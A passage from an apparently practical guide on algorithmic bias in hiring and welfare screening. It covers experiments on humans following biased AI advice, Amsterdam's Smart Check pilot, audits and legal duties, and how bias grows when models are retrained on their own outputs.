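In the second experiment, participants' stereotyping reached 46% of the level in the stereotyped advice. When the advice reversed the stereotype, their reversed stereotyping reached only 29% of the advice's level. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice has less influence when it challenges a stereotype.

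Part of this difference may come from where people started. Suppose people start with a stereotyping score of 5 and get advice that scores 50 in either direction. If both kinds of advice move them by 20, they end up at 25 in one direction or 15 in the other, which is 50% or 30% of the advice's score. How often people accepted the recommendations is better evidence of resistance. Participants accepted advice about men's faces less often when it didn't fit the stereotype, but for women's faces this made no difference.

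Tilting advice against a known human bias is a risky safeguard, because it can replace one bias with its opposite. A fluent explanation can also give advice more influence, whether or not the advice is right. In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5, an older language model, turned the traits into short descriptions of each person. Amplification and reversal occurred again, and the descriptions made counter-stereotypical advice more persuasive than the highlighted traits had.

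### Human review of hiring advice

The European Commission's research centre tested human oversight on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decide how much borrowed money to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. They then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both traits.

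Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no advice. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their screen also showed the model's grade for each characteristic, so they could see that it graded men higher than women.

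The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. They followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice still changed who got chosen:

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias remained |
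| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants also tended to prefer applicants from their own country. Their stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they received fair advice, generic advice or no advice. The fair model therefore neither reduced nor increased the influence of people's own biases.

Most participants would have earned more money by following either model every time. A reviewer who is judged on results may therefore have a reason to accept discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

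*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The researchers recruited 528 people online in the US to screen candidates for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth man was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. Participants who followed the instructions therefore had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other.

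The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias. They based the moderate level on the racial preferences of three real language models. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
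| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without advice, but when given biased advice they largely copied the bias, even when the advice excluded one group completely. Unlike in the experiments on first impressions, advice that went against the usual stereotype influenced them about as much as advice that fitted it.

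Judging the advice to be poor gave participants limited protection from its bias. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without advice. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

The candidates' equal qualifications probably explain much of the difference from the Commission's study. When four résumés are equally good, a recommendation is an easy way to choose between them. The Commission's applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave participants other reasons to choose. Biased advice is likely to matter most in close decisions, and a reviewer who looks at only one such decision may see nothing wrong.

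Neither experiment involved real jobs. The Commission tested professionals, but the applicants they assessed were described by short lists of characteristics. Wilson and colleagues used fuller résumés, but a language model had written them, and most participants had little or no hiring experience. The Danish recruiters described earlier were filling real vacancies, and those who consulted an algorithm's list before doing their own search ended up with candidates less skewed toward men than the list was. Human review can therefore weaken a system's bias, but builders can't assume it will.

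### When reviewers see each other's judgements

Software often shows people what others have decided, such as earlier interviewers' ratings of a candidate. This can amplify bias even if no model is giving advice. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested this effect in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*. Their 2,400 participants looked at 100 blue and green dots for one second and said which colour was more common.

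The researchers paid everyone for correct answers. They also paid some participants for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, which made them want to see more of that colour but gave them no reason to answer differently. Participants working alone chose their paid colour 56.2% of the time. Others first saw how many of eight earlier participants had chosen each colour, and the researchers arranged this information so that the earlier participants appeared to share the viewer's bias. This group chose its paid colour 61.8% of the time.

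They were also more accurate, at 64.6% compared with 60.8% for those working alone. Hardy and colleagues explain both effects with one equation:

log odds of answering "green" = α(k − n/2) + γ + β

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of answering "green" to the chance of answering "blue". Of the n earlier participants, k answered "green". The term γ is the evidence in the picture, β is the viewer's own bias toward green, and α is how much weight the viewer gives to other people's answers. Those answers contain useful evidence, which improves accuracy, but they also contain the earlier participants' bias. Viewers don't account for that bias, so it counts once through β and again through k.

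In the fitted model, α was about 0.23, so seeing that six of eight people had answered "green" added 0.46 to the log odds. The average bias of people working alone was only 0.27.

Resampling corrects for this by changing which earlier judgements each viewer sees:

1. Estimate each person's bias from all their judgements, and the evidence in each picture from everyone's judgements of it.
2. For each judgement xⱼ made by person j, calculate qⱼ(xⱼ), the chance that someone with that person's bias would make it. Then calculate p(xⱼ), the chance that someone with the average bias of the whole population would make it.
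3. Give the judgement a weight of w̃ⱼ = p(xⱼ)/qⱼ(xⱼ). An answer that goes against a person's bias gets a higher weight.
4. Divide each weight by the total for the group, wⱼ = w̃ⱼ / Σw̃, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Draw eight judgements at random using these weights, allowing repeats, and show them to the next viewer. Make a new draw for each viewer.

Suppose a picture gives no useful evidence, so an unbiased person would choose each colour half the time. Eight biased people each have a 75% chance of choosing green, and six choose green while two choose blue. Each "green" gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and each "blue" gets 0.5/0.25 = 2. The six greens add up to 4 and so do the two blues, so the next viewer will see four of each on average, instead of six greens and two blues.

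Hardy and colleagues tested this in two more experiments. In the first, with 2,464 people, everyone in a network was paid for the same colour. In the second, with 960 people, the most biased participants' judgements were the most likely to reach others.

| | Alone | In a network | In a network with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the paid colour (2,464 people) | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Answered correctly (2,464 people) | 57.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
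| Chose the paid colour (960 people) | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Resampling removed about four fifths of the amplification in the first of these experiments and almost three quarters in the second. It did not significantly reduce accuracy in either experiment compared with an ordinary network. It also reduced bias in simulations of larger networks where a few people had most of the influence.

The method can be used without knowing the right answers, which makes it appealing for hiring. But it requires enough judgements from each person to estimate their bias, and a suitable population average to aim for. In these experiments, half the participants had a reason to prefer one colour and half the other, so their biases cancelled out. If nearly all of a firm's recruiters underrate women, the average recruiter does too, and resampling toward that average will preserve the bias.

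Resampling also shows people an altered count of others' decisions, and an employer would have to disclose this. Hiding colleagues' ratings until each reviewer has submitted their own is simpler, but reviewers would lose the useful information in those ratings. People may also be harder to influence on questions that matter to them than on the colour of dots.

### Which designs help

None of these studies compared the main safeguards on the same task, so we can't rank the safeguards by the size of their effects. Resampling addresses only the bias that people pick up from one another, not bias in the model.

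Giving people better advice has the strongest support. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with three simple programs: one that was always correct, one that gave answers about 25 points too high, and one that made random errors that were just as large on average. Participants again made their estimates before seeing the program's answer. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased program, their estimates rose from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. The random errors didn't make them significantly more biased.

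The effects grew with practice. Among people who used only one program for longer, the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points and the biased one shifted estimates by 5.0 points. Participants in the original experiment thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers found that both had influenced them equally. Asking reviewers is therefore a poor way to check whether a system has affected their judgement.

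No hiring system is always right, so this experiment shows the best case for accurate advice. The Commission's study is closer to real use, and its fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Balanced advice did no detectable harm in the résumé experiment, but participants there had no significant bias for it to remove.

Asking people to decide before they see the system's advice doesn't stop them from learning its bias over many cases. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's face and dot experiments decided first, and their first answers still became more biased. These experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether deciding first slows the learning. Deciding first can still protect a decision from the advice on that particular case, provided the reviewer doesn't change it afterwards. It also leaves a record of each reviewer's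 independent judgement, which an employer can check for change over time.

Warnings have helped in a simple task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The right answer depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 pictures and wrong advice on the other ten, all of which had the same mix of colours. The volunteers then classified more pictures without the AI.

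In the first experiment, 175 students got different information about the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of picture on which its advice was wrong:

| What students learned about the AI | Errors with its advice | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |

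Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy. Their results fit this conclusion, but the difference between the group that learned about the system's errors and the group that learned about its accuracy was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between students who learned that 20% of the advice was wrong and those who learned nothing about its quality, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted task.

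In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors on these pictures, from about 30% to 17% while people had the advice and from about 28% to 14% afterwards. But in the third experiment, people who got both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI, so it would have been better not to give the advice.

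Warned participants could check the AI by looking at the cells, but a recruiter has no similar way to check who will do a job well. The Commission's participants also knew that the generic model might lead them to discriminate, yet they were no less likely to follow it than the fair one. A warning is probably most useful when people have something to check the advice against, such as a work sample or a clear list of requirements.

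The evidence for training is weaker. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when they must press the same key for, say, a racial group and high status. Taking it first was associated with a 13% increase in the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs.

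The University of Washington describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the result. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. For Asian candidates, the change came from participants selecting fewer of them for low-status jobs. The study also didn't find that the test made people better at resisting biased advice in particular. An employer could include the test in its training at little cost, but shouldn't count on it to correct a biased system.

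The professionals the Commission interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them data on their performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test any of these measures. Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest exploring ways to base overrides on factors only a person can judge, and to check the overrides for bias. Both would matter even with a fair system, because a reviewer who overrules its advice can reintroduce the bias its builders removed.

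## Piloting, auditing and monitoring the system in use

Tests before release use past cases. Once a system is in use, the people it assesses may differ from those in the tests, staff may use its output in unexpected ways, and its mistakes have consequences. Amsterdam tested and corrected a welfare model before using it, then found a new bias when it tried the model on live applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

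In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records and visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and screen applications with less bias than its caseworkers did.

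Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its documentation. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned the totals.

The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", using labels from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label subjectively. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model's 15 features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can be proxies for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 was sent for investigation, and staff made the final decisions.

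To measure bias, the city chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that every group should bear it equally. These are the first model's results, with the city's measure in the second row:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
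| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Among people whose applications didn't warrant investigation, it was about 70% more likely to do so. The city's figure is smaller because its denominator includes people whose applications did warrant investigation, whom the model could not wrongly flag. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation-worthy". Because these base rates differ, the measures conflict, and Dutch applicants look worse off by the measure in the last row.

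The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers' errors too, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other applications. The share of applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal in the two groups. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

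A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but still asked the city to end the experiment. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that a fairness test can't resolve.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register dates it to April through July.) The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

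The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on outside consultants. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still gives the finding from before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process.

### Why the bias may have reversed

The excess of flags is the easiest part to explain. More than half of the training cases were positive, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. If nothing else differs between the two populations, the correction is:

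real odds = odds implied by the score × (real odds of a positive / training odds of a positive)

Suppose exactly half of the training cases were positive and 7% of real applications are. A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 gives odds of 0.096, so the city would be investigating people with about a 9% chance of having a problem. The 7% is only the share caseworkers flagged, and the true share of problem applications may differ, so the example shows the direction of the error better than its size.

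Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher cutoff would have solved this problem but that the reversed bias is harder to explain. The two may be connected, because the city's measure depends on how many people the model flags. If the first model had flagged everybody, it would have wrongly flagged 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones, because a larger share of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. The nationality gap could therefore have reversed without any change in how the model ranked people. Comparing false positive rates in the pilot would help test this.

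Reweighting may also have overcorrected, because the city chose weights that closed a gap in older applications and the gap may have been smaller in the new ones. But the city reweighted only by nationality, so this may not explain why the gender gap also reversed.

The training data, which covered only people the city had already investigated, may explain why the first model was biased against men and non-Dutch applicants. If caseworkers were too quick to flag women and Dutch applicants, the records for those groups would include more people with nothing wrong, and the model would learn to treat those groups as low-risk. This would be the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described, but it doesn't explain why the pilot was biased in the opposite direction.

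The people judging the applications could also have affected the measured errors. Before the pilot, experts rechecked the model's decisions without any consequences for applicants, whereas the investigations during the pilot were real. If investigators applied a different standard, the measured errors would change even if the model behaved the same way.

Some of the reversal could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women. A model that was equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, the city would have needed about 3,500 people of each sex.

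We can't tell which of these causes mattered most. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two processes. The city could have learned more by letting caseworkers continue to make the decisions, recording which applications the model would have flagged, and investigating a random sample of all applications. That would have shown how both processes treated the same people, including those neither flagged. Random investigations also burden applicants, so the sample should be no larger than necessary.

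The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. Stopping was still reasonable, because the city had promised a system that was fairer and more accurate than its caseworkers and could not show that it was either.

### Checking each position separately

A vendor may run hundreds of models at once, and an overall result can hide differences between them. In the pymetrics study described earlier, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact only when they analyzed each position separately. The study covers 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

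Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains this with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 of 400 (50%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 420 of 600 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.71 |
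| Both jobs together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio is above the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the finance job is well below it. A Black applicant whom the finance model rejects does not benefit when the warehouse model selects other Black applicants.

Pooling positions can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single position. Suppose the system recommends 80% of each group for one job and 20% of each group for another. If 80 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first job and the rest apply for the second, the pooled recommendation rates are 68% for white applicants and 32% for Black applicants.

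The share of affected positions can also understate the problem. About 11% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, but those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. Similarly, the 5.32% of positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-selected group in those positions, another 40,833 of their applications would have gone forward.

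Dividing applicants by both race and sex also showed that models for 8.48% of positions had adverse impact against Black women, and 43.84% of Black women's applications went to those positions. Checking each position worked better than checking groups of similar jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled positions into broad occupations, they could detect the adverse impact only in architecture and engineering.

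Researchers can detect some harms only by following applicants across employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. An audit of one employer would miss this pattern, even if it checked every position.

The study has large gaps. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They also couldn't measure whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model is unlawful or inaccurate.

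### Whether audits change what companies do

The best evidence that audits work comes from software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017 the Gender Shades audit tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on pictures of members of parliament. All three made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

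A second test in August 2018 used the same pictures, which the companies had not received. It also included two companies that the first audit had left out. The table shows the difference in error rates between the groups on which each product did worst and best:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
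| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The audited companies all released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. Error rates for women with darker skin fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error fell too. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, which suggests it contributed to the improvement. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, since nobody knows how their products would have scored in 2017.

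The second test was also a useful check on IBM's own figures. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin on its copy of the test, while the independent test found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the predictions its software made with at least 99% confidence.

Fixing bias in the audited task does not fix it in related tasks. A later US government study tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, the software wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

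New York City's experience with compulsory audits has been less encouraging. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates notice. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. An independent auditor must carry out the audit and report selection rates by race, sex and combinations of the two, but the law sets no pass mark.

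For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only when a tool largely determines a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same software and have different duties. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, has no such tool or considers its tool exempt.

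Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above four fifths. This could mean that the tools were fair, but employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. The fine for not publishing an audit is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing evidence of adverse impact could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

Published results can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and found that many tools' selection ratios could fall below four fifths once applicants whose race or sex was missing were taken into account. For example, if 100 men and 100 women state their sex, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 45 of the women, the ratio is 0.90. If it also selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women who didn't state their sex, the ratio for all applicants is 0.70.

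For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to report how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have no gap between groups at the median but a large one at its cutoff. The city's example calculation also appears to pool different employers' data, which could hide the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city found one problem when it checked 32 companies, and the state auditors found at least 17. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says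 that the city has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the department enforcing the law has more money and staff and is taking a more aggressive approach, though not specifically toward hiring tools.

The two cases differ in ways that probably matter. In the face study, outsiders chose the test, named the companies and repeated it. In New York, employers decide whether a tool is covered, pay the auditor and face no limit on how much bias they can report. Outsiders could also buy access to the face software and test it, which is rarely possible with a hiring system.

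### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit or select workers, or if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

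Checking for bias often requires sensitive information, such as ethnicity, that data protection law restricts. Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use this information to find and correct bias when doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must limit access to it, must not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

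Article 15 covers systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later receives. Providers must also monitor their systems after release. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

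The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026, the date that Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits. Builders should therefore check the date in the Act's current text.

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring software as it does any other selection method. Under its disparate-impact rules, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that would have excluded fewer people from that group. The four-fifths rule is only a guide to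 when to look more closely, so a selection-rate ratio of 0.81 does not make a tool lawful.

Federal enforcement has become less certain since President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases less priority. But an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, and applicants can still sue. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that these rules remain one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening. Burrows, who previously chaired the federal agency that enforces the rules, sees the central question as whether a tool measures what the job requires. An employer should therefore keep evidence of that as well as records of selection rates.

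### What to record and when to stop

When Amsterdam reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't recreate the original division between training and test data, and some results differed from those in its own bias report. An organisation should therefore keep enough information to repeat each check:

- the version of the model, the data used to train and test it, and the cutoff in force on each date
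- each person's score, the system's recommendation, the human decision and any later outcome
- each person's group, stored separately with restricted access, and how many people's groups are unknown
- outcomes for a random sample of people the system would have rejected, where the organisation can obtain them fairly and lawfully

Auditors should report results separately for each position or type of decision, at the cutoff that staff actually use. The results should cover combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex, and groups that earlier corrections did not target, such as parents in Amsterdam. When a position has few applicants, combining several months of data for that position is safer than adding data from other jobs.

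Testing many positions for adverse impact produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues initially found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 of 772 positions, and in 82 after correcting for the number of tests. An organisation could investigate every position flagged before the correction and reserve automatic halts for those still flagged after it.

Before the system goes live, the organization using it should decide what would make it stop the system, because nobody has a result to defend yet. A large gap between groups that is unlikely to be due to chance is one good reason. The organization should also stop the system if it performs no better than the process it replaced, or if missing data make its effects impossible to measure. The more harm a system could do, the less evidence should be needed to stop it. For example, a system that sends investigators to people's homes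 should be stopped on weaker evidence than one that changes the order of a list. The organization should test the system again whenever there is a new model version, a different cutoff or a marked change in who applies.

A plan for halting a system also needs a tested fallback. When Amsterdam halted its system, it returned to the caseworkers whose bias against women and Dutch applicants it had already measured. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

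## Retraining on data the system has influenced

Most systems need retraining because applicants, jobs and medical practice change. By then the system has influenced the new data. Some of the labels may be its own predictions, and the people it rejected may have no label. A small bias can therefore grow from one version to the next, even if each version closely matches the data it learned from.

### How far the bias can grow

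Taori and Hashimoto analysed what happens when a model's own labels enter its later training data. The first model learns only from human labels. In each later round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k others. The developer adds both batches to the old data and trains a new model on all of it.

Suppose the training method is consistently calibrated, so that on average a model's bias differs from the bias in its training data by at most δ. Then no later model's expected bias will differ from the bias in the original human labels by more than:

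maximum amplification = δ × (m + k)/m

Fresh human labels stop the bias from growing indefinitely. Each new batch contains m examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the model. If the model's bias exceeds that of the original data by x, only the model-labeled share of the batch, k/(m + k), carries that excess. Training can add up to δ more, so the next model's excess is at most δ + x × k/(m + k). This limit stops growing once x reaches δ(m + k)/m.

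This example uses a δ of 2 percentage points and ignores the older data, which only slows the growth. If people label half of each new batch (m = k), the worst case rises from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and never passes 4. If the model labels four examples for every one that people label (k = 4m), the worst case rises from 2 points to 3.6, then 4.9, and the limit is 10. With no fresh human labels, it grows without limit. The limit is δ divided by the human share of new labels, so halving δ lowers it as much as doubling that share.

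The theorem assumes that the model affects only the labels, not which photographs people take or who applies for a job. It also assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset, and that people's labels keep their original level of bias. That last assumption can fail if the people labelling have worked with the model and drifted toward its answers. The limit covers only the bias that the loop adds, not any bias already in the original labels.

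### Three tests, and why sampling is steadier

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. They estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate it.

In the mildest case, a network sorted small images into ten categories, and half the images were dogs. After 90 rounds of retraining, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the network supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. Not retraining would have avoided the small increase in bias but left the network less accurate.

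The second task used the activity photographs from the cooking example. Among activities that mostly showed women, women made up 70% of the people in the data, but the first model labelled 90% as women, so δ was about 20 points. Even when people supply half the new labels, the theorem's limit on amplification is 40 points. That would take the share of women past 100%, so the limit rules nothing out. After 16 rounds, the share was 95% when the model supplied half the labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. Activities that mostly showed men shifted toward men at the same time, so a check on the overall share of women could have missed both changes.

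In the third test, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences and supplied 80% of the new training text. One version used sampling, which picks each word at random from the likelier ones. Another used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole sentence. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Human completions averaged 0.1 quotation marks. With sampling, the model's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theorem's estimated limit.

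Sampling answers from the model's predicted probabilities is more stable because it keeps δ small, provided the model has learned those probabilities well. Always choosing the most likely answer can exaggerate a majority, as with the doctors and nurses, and the next model then learns from the exaggerated labels.

The dog classifier also chose the most likely answer, yet it stayed stable. Taori and Hashimoto argue that this is because networks that fit their training examples exactly tend to behave like samplers: where they cannot distinguish between cases, their answers reproduce the mix of labels in the training data. They tried to produce this behaviour in the beam-search model by training it for five times as long. Its final average fell from 5.7 quotation marks to 0.8, but its text became less coherent and its memorisation rate rose from 11% to 25%, which would make the method a poor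 choice for a model trained on personal records.

An employer can get the benefit without randomising its decisions by marking which labels came from the model and leaving them out of the next training set. Similarly, Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking their system's translations when they worried that it would learn from its own output online.

### Models trained on their own text

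The theorem does not apply to a model that trains only on its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this case with a language model of half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had it generate new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds.

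In some runs, the model continued a human biography from its first 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and in others it imitated three human examples. Each round of training started from either the latest model or an earlier one.

To measure bias, the researchers had the model read real biographies and choose between two professions. The gap is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. They also tracked its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Before any training on its own text, the model had a gap of 13.18 points and an MMLU score of 42.14.

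| Later training | Gap after one round | Final gap | MMLU after one round | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies again | 12.57 | 12.57 | 40.31 | 34.57 |
| Own text from opening words, same model continued | 15.84 | 19.38 | 41.97 | 32.08 |
| Own text from examples, same model continued | 16.36 | 13.45 | 40.55 | 24.63 |
| Own text from opening words, restarted each round | 17.51 | 17.92 | 42.16 | 39.14 |
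| Own text from examples, restarted each round | 16.39 | 18.90 | 41.49 | 37.31 |

(The human-text run had four further rounds, and the others had five.)

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model's general abilities decline. The first-round results support this conclusion, since the gap widened by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four settings while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points.

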